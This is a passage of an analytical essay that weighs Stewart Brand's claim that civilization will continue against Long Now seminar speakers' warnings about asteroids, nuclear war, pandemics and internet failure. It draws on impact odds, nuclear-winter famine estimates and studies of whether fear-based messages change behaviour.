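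In 2004 Schweickart said that astronomers had found about 700 of some 1,100 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. They have now found nearly all of those that could end civilization, according to Supercluster, and none is on course to hit Earth. The surveys showed that people were already safer than the average odds had implied, so nobody had to move an asteroid.

Smaller asteroids are still a problem. Astronomers have found just under half of the roughly 25,000 that are about 140 metres across, which could destroy a large city. There are also about 230,000 of around 50 metres, far fewer than Lu's figure of a million. If Lu based his 30 percent chance of a "city killer" hitting the Earth in our children's lifetime on that million, the smaller population would reduce it to about 8 percent. His point about detection still holds. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 two days after its closest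 approach to the Earth, and briefly estimated a 3 percent chance that it would hit us in 2032.

Schweickart's most striking example, the asteroid 1950 DA, now looks less threatening. Brand wrote that astronomers had tracked it since 1950, that it had a 1-in-300 chance of hitting the Earth on 16 March 2880, and that "orbital mechanics are destiny". But according to CNEOS, NASA's centre for the study of near-Earth objects, astronomers watched it for 17 days and then lost it for half a century. The 1-in-300 figure was the top of a range that began at zero, because nobody knew which way the asteroid spins. The heat it absorbs from sunlight and radiates away pushes it very slightly in a direction that depends on the spin, and over nine centuries the effect becomes large. This also suggests a cheap defence, since with centuries of warning people might divert 1950 DA by dusting it with chalk or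 charcoal.

The European Space Agency later recalculated the odds with measurements up to December 2021. ESA's *Impact threat analysis update completed for 1950 DA* puts them at about 1 in 50,000, and its *Risk list* (2026) still gave nearly the same figure on 5 November. NASA's estimate in October 2026 was about 17 times higher, at 1 in 3,000. Even that is a tenth of the estimate Schweickart's audience heard.

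### What a one-kilometre asteroid would do

Brand wrote in his summary of the Lu seminar that a kilometre-size asteroid "would destroy all of humanity permanently". Schweickart's figures make that very doubtful. He put the chance of a 100,000-megaton impact at 10 percent in 100,000 years, or about one every million years. An impact of that size corresponds to a rock slightly more than a kilometre wide. At that rate, there should have been more than 60 since the dinosaurs died out, and several since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, but the fossil record does not contain a mass extinction every million years.

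Our ancestors' survival of past asteroid impacts, like the world's survival of the Cold War, proves little on its own, but many other large animals survived the impacts too. The ten-kilometre asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had about a thousand times the volume of a one-kilometre asteroid and, at the same speed, a thousand times the energy. Schweickart says that even this impact left about a third of species alive.

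People who depend on harvests and ports would still suffer terribly. Steven Ward and Erik Asphaug simulated an asteroid like 1950 DA landing 600 kilometres off the American coast, as described in Scientific American's *2880 Asteroid Impact Simulation Suggests Tsunamis Could Hammer Atlantic Coast*. In the simulation, waves of 400 feet reached beaches from Cape Cod to Cape Hatteras within two hours, and waves of 30 to 50 feet reached Europe after eight. The simulation covered only the water, but dust and soot in the upper air could also cause crop failures far from the coast, which might kill more people than the waves. Such an impact would be a global catastrophe, and perhaps cause a collapse, but it is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

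### Rhodes on useless weapons

Asteroids are in some ways the easiest threat to manage, because no country wants one to strike and an asteroid does not change course to evade a defence. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, belong to governments that have reasons to keep them.

Rhodes, who won a Pulitzer Prize for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, spoke on 21 September 2010. The evening began with an animated map of the world's 2,053 nuclear explosions from 1945 to 1998, which Rhodes described as a strange form of communication between nations. According to Brand's summary of *Twilight of the Bombs* (Rhodes, 2010), the Cold War cost $18.5 trillion, including $7.8 trillion for nuclear weapons. Repairing America's bridges, schools, and water and gas lines would have cost $2.2 trillion. The United States was still spending $50 billion a year on a much smaller arsenal.

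Rhodes said participants from all the Cold War powers had told him everyone knew the bombs must not be used. Governments kept building them largely to look "ahead" to their own voters, though any number beyond a couple of dozen was "functionally meaningless". Over dinner he said people may one day see the weapons as a fetish that served only "to keep a bizarre form of score".

Two of the summary's figures are wrong, though neither error affects the argument. It puts the peak Soviet arsenal at 95,000 weapons, more than twice the usual estimate, and the Hiroshima bomb at 1.5 kilotons instead of about 15.

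The argument is weaker on deterrence, because a government that never intends to fire its weapons may still believe that owning them prevents an attack. Rhodes almost concedes this in his remark about a couple of dozen warheads, which implies that the first few did serve a purpose. The argument is strong against having thousands of warheads, but it does not show that the right number is zero. His stories of Cold War close calls are better support for zero, because even a small arsenal is dangerous if deterrence can fail by accident. Long Now, announcing another Rhodes event in 2015, mentioned that he had described many close calls that were never publicized.

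Rhodes saw signs that abolishing nuclear weapons was possible. Governments were counting and securing their weapons-grade uranium, and inspectors were getting into more places. India and Pakistan kept their weapons in separate parts that would take time to assemble. Reactors could burn the material from old warheads, which was one reason he had come to support nuclear power. He proposed ten steps to abolition and worried that the United States might be the greatest obstacle.

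### Nuclear weapons since 2010

Some of this went well. By the end of 2013, American reactors had used fuel made from about 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. The world had about 22,000 nuclear weapons when Rhodes spoke and about 12,200 at the start of 2025. But most of the decline came from the United States and Russia dismantling weapons they had already retired. China's arsenal more than doubled over the same period, to about 600. India has put nuclear missiles on submarines, which makes it hard to store warheads separately from missiles.

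The treaties have fared worse. Five months before the seminar, the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Rhodes was right that the United States could block disarmament, but Russia and China have since done at least as much to set it back.

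He noted that only North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in this century, and hoped those tests might be the last. He was nearly right. North Korea tested four more, the last in September 2017, and by the end of 2025 no country had openly tested another. That restraint is now less secure, because Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023 and President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing.

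### Eagleman's six steps

Eagleman, a member of the Long Now Foundation's board, spoke on 1 April 2010. His list, in Brand's summary of *Six Easy Steps to Avert the Collapse of Civilization* (Eagleman, 2010), was:

1. "Try not to cough on one another." Remote work, telemedicine and medical alerts can slow epidemics.
2. "Don't lose things." Libraries burn and skills die out, so people should keep copies of knowledge in many places.
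3. "Tell each other faster." Early warnings can stop one disaster from causing the next. After the Haiti earthquake that January, a website collected reports from mobile phones to guide rescuers.
4. "Mitigate tyranny." Soviet censorship protected a false theory of farming that starved millions.
5. "Get more brains involved in solving problems." Free online courses can reach people whom universities do not.
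6. "Try not to run out of energy." Email, online shopping and video meetings save fuel and paper.

The internet is central to every step. Eagleman explained why in *Six Ways the Internet May Save Civilization*, an essay for Brockman's website Edge (Eagleman, 2010). He had once assumed that modern civilization would fall to some traditional cause, such as disease or exhausted resources, but fast communication changed his mind. His plan draws on the fall of Rome and the Maya, and it offers little protection against nuclear war. He conceded that there are "several existential threats the Internet does not address", but Brand's summary omits this qualification.

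### The steps and Covid-19

Ten years later, the Covid-19 pandemic tested Eagleman's advice on epidemics. In his essay, he had predicted that businesses could keep supply chains running while as many people as possible stayed home. This would "reduce host density below the tipping point", so the microbes would run out of people to infect.

The tipping point is the level at which each infected person infects, on average, one other. Early in the pandemic, without precautions, each infected person infected about three others. To bring that number below one, people had to cut the contacts that spread the virus by more than two thirds. But only a little over a third of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and the share was smaller in poorer countries. Many governments got the number below one in the spring of 2020, but they also had to close schools, shops and restaurants, and infections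 rose again when people started meeting again. Later variants spread more easily and required deeper cuts. About 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than in normal years.

Eagleman was right that remote work could keep much of the economy going, which few people had planned for in 2010. But food and medical care still depended on people who went to work in person. If an infection were much deadlier, like the engineered ones Rees fears, many of those workers might reasonably refuse to go in. Eagleman was also too optimistic about stopping the disease.

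His advice to "tell each other faster" did better. Chinese scientists posted the virus's genome online on 11 January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days, without needing a sample. Volunteers received the first trial doses in March, and regulators approved vaccines in December. But a week before the genome appeared, police in Wuhan had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in an online chat. The authorities could easily trace his warning because it was online. False claims about the vaccines later spread online to people who might otherwise have taken them. Eagleman had expected readers to sift good information from bad, but many did not.

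### If the internet fails

Brand ends his summary of the Eagleman seminar with the question of what happens if the Net goes down, and the answer that it may have to fail a few times before people learn to defend it properly. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because a failure during an epidemic would take away remote work, medical alerts and online libraries all at once.

Learning from failures works if the early ones are small. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption in Tonga cut the country's only undersea internet cable, and the main island had little or no internet for about five weeks, when people most needed to call for help. Because their own networks still worked, other countries were able to send ships and aircraft, and a repair vessel mended the cable. After a worldwide failure, every country would need help at the same time, and hospitals, banks and food suppliers would need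 ways of working offline that they had already practised. The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta disc is an offline backup of languages, but it doesn't include instructions for running services such as hospitals.

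## Brand's own case: civilization continues

Brand does not expect anyone to need a backup for the whole of civilization. He argued this most fully in "Unending World", a 17-minute illustrated talk outside the Long Now seminars. According to the note *Unending World* from Works in Progress, the magazine that puts his drafts online, he gave the talk in December 2023 at a workshop of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. He published the text in October 2024 because he thought people were misusing the term "existential threat".

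### The argument of "Unending World"

*Unending World* (Brand, 2024) starts with Brand's childhood. He was seven when an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and he thinks the mushroom cloud became humanity's first shared picture of itself. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that his home town of Rockford, Illinois, made machine tools and supposedly ranked seventh among Soviet targets. He had nightmares of being the only person left alive there (Cowen, 2022, *Stewart Brand on Starting Things and Staying Curious*).

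Photographs of the whole Earth later gave people a more hopeful image, but Brand thinks people kept the dread and now apply it to mass extinction, climate change and artificial intelligence. They add up the percentage risks and cannot see how anyone will survive the century. He thinks this makes them helpless and afraid of anything new, and that they are mistaken because none of these things would end civilization.

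Brand's main evidence is the Second World War. By his figures, the Hiroshima bomb burned five square miles and killed 75,000 people, but incendiary bombs had already burned 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed 83,000. American bombers burned 69 Japanese cities in all. Brand shows Hiroshima, Tokyo, Dresden, Hamburg and Warsaw in ruins and then as they look now. He concludes that a massive nuclear war would traumatize civilization, which would then "rise from the ashes".

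He next shows a chart of 109 major regimes over 5,000 years. States and empires die regularly, but they have never all been gone at once. "Civilizations come and go," he says. "Civilization continues." He admits that today's global civilization has no other to replace it. Brand thinks its complexity makes it robust, not fragile as many people believe, because it consists of many different societies, "each capable of flourishing alone".

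The rest of the talk is about how to use the 5,000 years or more that Brand thinks remain. People already know how to pay for and repair undersea cables and bridges. He wants them to treat rivers, ecosystems and the climate as infrastructure too, and calls a society that can do this a "planetary civilization". Its goal would be to keep the stable climate of the past 10,000 years, in which farming and cities developed.

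### Pace layers in an oil crisis

Brand explains the benefits of complexity with a model he calls pace layers. His essay *Pace Layering* (Long Now, 2025) divides a healthy civilization into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion and art, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture, and nature. He adapted the idea from ecologists who studied how forests cope with change. A pine needle changes within a year, a stand of trees over a couple of centuries, and the whole biome over ten thousand years. The fast parts respond to shocks, and the slow parts can carry on. Useful innovations gradually spread from the fast layers to the slow ones.

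Denmark's 1973 oil crisis is a good example, though not one of Brand's. The country got about nine tenths of its energy from oil, nearly all of it imported, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. People cycled on empty motorways during car-free Sundays, and for a while saving energy was in fashion. In commerce, households bought less fuel and small workshops began to sell wind turbines. Over the following decade, engineers converted power stations from oil to coal and laid pipes to carry their waste heat to homes. Parliament passed a heat-planning law in 1979 and ruled out nuclear power in 1985. Co-operative ownership of turbines became part of Danish culture, and wind now supplies more than half of the country's electricity. Nature, the slowest layer, absorbed the carbon dioxide from the extra coal.

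Denmark adapted layer by layer, much as Brand's model predicts, although ministers banned Sunday driving within weeks, which is fast for governance. But the Danes also had time, intact farms and foreign coal suppliers. A shock that starts in nature is harder to absorb, because a failed harvest affects every other layer within a year. Brand accepts this for forests, saying fire or disease can upset the whole system, "sometimes all the way down to the biome level".

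The Long Now essay has another weakness as evidence. Brand writes that all civilizations suffer shocks and "only the ones that absorb the shocks survive". If so, every civilization that has lasted will look good at absorbing shocks, including one about to meet a shock too big for it.

### Continuity as a mission

The Long Now Foundation's projects are mostly about maintaining things that change slowly. In *Escaping the Digital Dark Age*, Brand (1999) called the loss of computer files a "civilizational issue", because data had a half-life of about five years, while civilizational time is measured in centuries. He told the physicist Sean Carroll that the foundation's clock is a "Statue of continuity" (Carroll, 2026, *Stewart Brand on Maintenance as an Organizing Principle*). He hopes the clock will have keepers like those of the Ise shrine in Japan, who have rebuilt their temple every 20 years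 for more than a millennium.

Rose (2026), in *Tech legend Stewart Brand on Musk, Bezos and his extraordinary life*, reports that the foundation also has a library of "books you would want to restart civilisation from scratch". The library makes sense as an inexpensive precaution, though it would be an odd thing to own for anyone certain that civilization will never stop.

### From a "dieback" to "extra resilient"

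Brand was much more worried in *Whole Earth Discipline*, his 2009 book on the environment. "All of that civilized sophistication could collapse", he wrote, if severe climate change left land everywhere able to support fewer people (extract on Perlego). If people did too little, he expected a war of all against all, with "a dieback measured in billions", according to Long Now's *Scale, Scope, Stakes, Speed*, a set of extracts he chose himself. His *Whole Earth Catalog* had opened with "We are as gods, and might as well get good at it." In 2009 he changed this to "HAVE to get good at it" because of climate change, according to Fortune (2010).

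By May 2010 Brand was a little calmer. In *Afterword*, Brand (2010) reported that his friend James Lovelock, the scientist whose warnings had alarmed him most, now thought the pace of warming less frightening. Brand distinguished "Warners", who respond to contrary evidence, from "Calamatists", who do not. He expected climate science to keep "alternately terrifying and mollifying us" until at least mid-century.

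In January 2022 Brand told Cowen that "the world-ending trope is just a waste of mind". He had seen many such alarms come to nothing, including peak oil and the Y2K computer bug, and his optimistic predictions had usually done better than his pessimistic ones. He still worried about American politics and cyberwar.

That September, in *“Life Goes On” With Stewart Brand* (Tivy and Ellison, 2022), Brand was less certain than he would be in "Unending World". He was still working out whether apocalyptic thinking was destructive or only a waste of time, and he said he was going "out on a limb" in calling global civilization robust. He also thought existential risk was a good concept to have around because "things really can end", but not one to obsess over.

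Brand's latest book, *Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One* (2026), is the first of 13 planned instalments, and "Unending World" is an early version of a later chapter. He told Carroll that good maintainers look after both a thing and the system around it, "at least two levels up". For a city, that would include the climate. He called climate change "quite dangerous" but was "pretty sure" that global civilization is "extra resilient".

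In 2009 Brand thought climate change could bring down civilization. By 2024 he thought it could not, though he still wanted large-scale action on it. He gives mostly general reasons about false alarms, but he could have added the more specific one that cheap solar power and new policies have lowered the warming forecasters expect this century.

### What the recovery of 1945 shows

Brand and the worried speakers agree on more than his talk implies. He expects calamities in the coming decades, and Rees thinks human extinction is unlikely. When Brand asked about a large comet hitting the Earth, Rees replied that the odds were close enough to zero to ignore. Brand and the worried speakers disagree about how bad the calamities could be, whether people would recover from them, and whether it helps to dwell on them.

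Brand is right about the bombed cities, and there is better evidence than his photographs. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most bombed Japanese cities had regained their relative size within about 15 years. Even after the atomic bombs, Nagasaki's population was back on its earlier growth path by 1960 and Hiroshima's by 1975.

But these cities recovered while much of the world was still functioning. American grain helped prevent famine in occupied Japan, and the Marshall Plan sent about $13 billion to Western Europe. Warsaw is a better case for Brand, since Poland received no Marshall money, but the United Nations relief agency still sent the country nearly $500 million in supplies. The war killed about 3 percent of the world's population, and farms across the Americas kept producing. The recovery shows that people rebuild ruined cities when they have food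 and help from elsewhere, and after a global nuclear war they might have neither.

### Smoke and famine

The amount of food left after a nuclear war would depend largely on smoke. In the theory of nuclear winter, sunlight heats the soot from burning cities until it rises above the rain clouds. Rain cannot wash it out there, so it dims the sun for years and crops fail far from the fighting. Brand told Tivy and Ellison that scientists had reduced this prediction to "at most" a "nuclear autumn".

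That was a fair account of the debate in the late 1980s, but newer climate models brought the larger effects back. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues published estimates in *Nature Food* of how many people would starve within two years if countries stopped trading food:

| War | Soot in the upper air | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | about 255 million |
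| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | about 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | about 5.3 billion |

Most of these deaths come from hunger, so counting destroyed cities, as Brand does, misses the larger part of the danger.

The critics mainly dispute the soot estimates. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn and stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes. In 2025 the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every stage, including how much fuel would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The biggest war in the table also uses more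 warheads than the approximately 3,900 that all nuclear states together had deployed at the start of 2025.

The fires of 1945 cannot settle the matter. Robock and Brian Zambri estimated that the 69 burned Japanese cities put about half a million tonnes of soot into the air, a tenth of the amount in the smallest war above. They could not detect a clear effect on global temperature, but they would not expect to with so little soot.

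Brand's best reply is that even the worst estimate leaves about a billion people alive, out of the 6.7 billion that Xia's team assumed. Xia's team found that Australia and New Zealand could probably still feed themselves, and researchers on emergency food think that seaweed, greenhouses and continued trade could save many others, so civilization could well survive somewhere. But if "civilization continues" can be true even when most people on Earth have died, it is not much of a reason to call the dread "grossly exaggerated".

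### The record without a gap

The unbroken record in Brand's chart is evidence that earlier hazards rarely, if ever, brought down civilization everywhere. If all cities and states had disappeared for 500 years and then returned, historians could see the gap. A common objection is that only survivors can draw such a chart. That is true of extinction, which would leave nobody to record it, but survivors could record a collapse.

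Civilization's unbroken record is weak evidence about the next 5,000 years, though. If the risk of a worldwide collapse were 2 percent in each century, the chance of getting through 50 centuries without one would be 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. An unbroken record so far would then be unsurprising, but the chance of getting through the next 50 centuries would also be only 36 percent, and Brand promises 5,000 years "at least".

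There is a better record than Brand's for judging the risk of extinction. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall argued in 2019 that humans would almost certainly not have survived for about 200,000 years if natural hazards had more than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping them out in any year. To check for survivorship bias, they looked at how long other mammals and extinct human relatives had lasted, and found similar or lower extinction rates. This supports Brand's confidence about volcanoes and comets, but it does not cover nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years, or engineered diseases, which are newer.

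Brand could fairly answer that nobody has shown how any of the usual threats would kill everyone. That is a good reason to doubt high estimates of the risk of extinction, but not to rule extinction out.

### One civilization with no neighbours

Brand's chart may have no gap mainly because the old civilizations were separate. Suppose there were eight, each in ruins a quarter of the time. If they rose and fell independently, all eight would be in ruins at once only 1 time in 65,000. If they were so closely linked that they always fell together, it would be 1 time in 4. The chance of a gap today depends on how closely the parts of civilization are linked.

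Brand told Carroll that the parts of civilization are different enough for one to collapse with little effect on the rest of the world. He also thinks they learn from each other's mistakes, and compares this to the passenger pigeon, whose disappearance warned Americans that they were about to lose the bison. He said earlier civilizations did not know that others had fallen, which is not quite true. The Roman general Scipio reportedly wept as he watched Carthage burn in 146 BC and said that Rome would one day suffer the same fate, but this foresight did not prevent Rome's fall. The pigeon comparison also requires two species, whereas Vinge pointed out that there is only one global civilization to learn from.

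The claim that each society could flourish alone is doubtful for most countries. Jonas Stehl and colleagues reported in *Nature Food* in 2025 that only Guyana, of 186 countries, produced enough of all seven food groups for a healthy diet. People can survive on a poorer diet than that, but many countries also import their fertilizer, fuel and medicines.

Trade makes the world safer in ordinary disasters, since a country with a bad harvest can buy food from one with a good harvest. It helps much less when harvests fail everywhere, or when governments panic and ban exports. Global civilization is therefore probably more robust than its predecessors against local shocks but more fragile against worldwide ones. Large countries such as the United States still support Brand's case, because they could feed themselves and rebuild a good deal of industry.

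### Does dread paralyse people?

Some evidence supports Brand. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56 percent agreed that "humanity is doomed", and 45 percent said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. The survey could not show that fear made them do less.

The experimental evidence is more mixed. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour modestly. The messages worked better when people also learned what they could do. Most of the studies concerned personal risks such as smoking, where one person's action makes an obvious difference.

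A 2024 experiment on climate change, with 59,000 people in 63 countries, is closer to Brand's subject. Gloomy messages made people much more willing to share information online. But none of the 11 approaches tested got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, and this exercise is close to what the Long Now Foundation recommends.

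Y2K, Brand's favourite example of a false alarm, also weakens his case. He says "it was nothing", but programmers had first spent years repairing old software, at an estimated cost of $300 billion or more. People did this work, one of the largest maintenance jobs in history, because they feared disaster. Some of the money was probably wasted, since countries that did little also had few problems. In 2009, Brand's own alarm about abrupt climate change led him to write a book and argue for nuclear power, rather than paralysing him.

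In a February 2026 interview published by the Hoover Institution, Brand gave another reason for distrusting imagined disasters. He said that people imagine how a new technology might go wrong, but "real stuff went wrong" instead, and society learned by correcting that. He thought this would happen with AI, as it had with machine guns and nuclear weapons. This approach is sensible for failures that leave people able to try again. But no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so the treaties and hotlines meant to prevent one came largely from imagining it. The same is true of asteroid defence, which Brand cites as proof that a planetary civilization is possible. Astronomers started looking for dangerous asteroids because they could imagine one destroying a city, although none has done so in recorded history.
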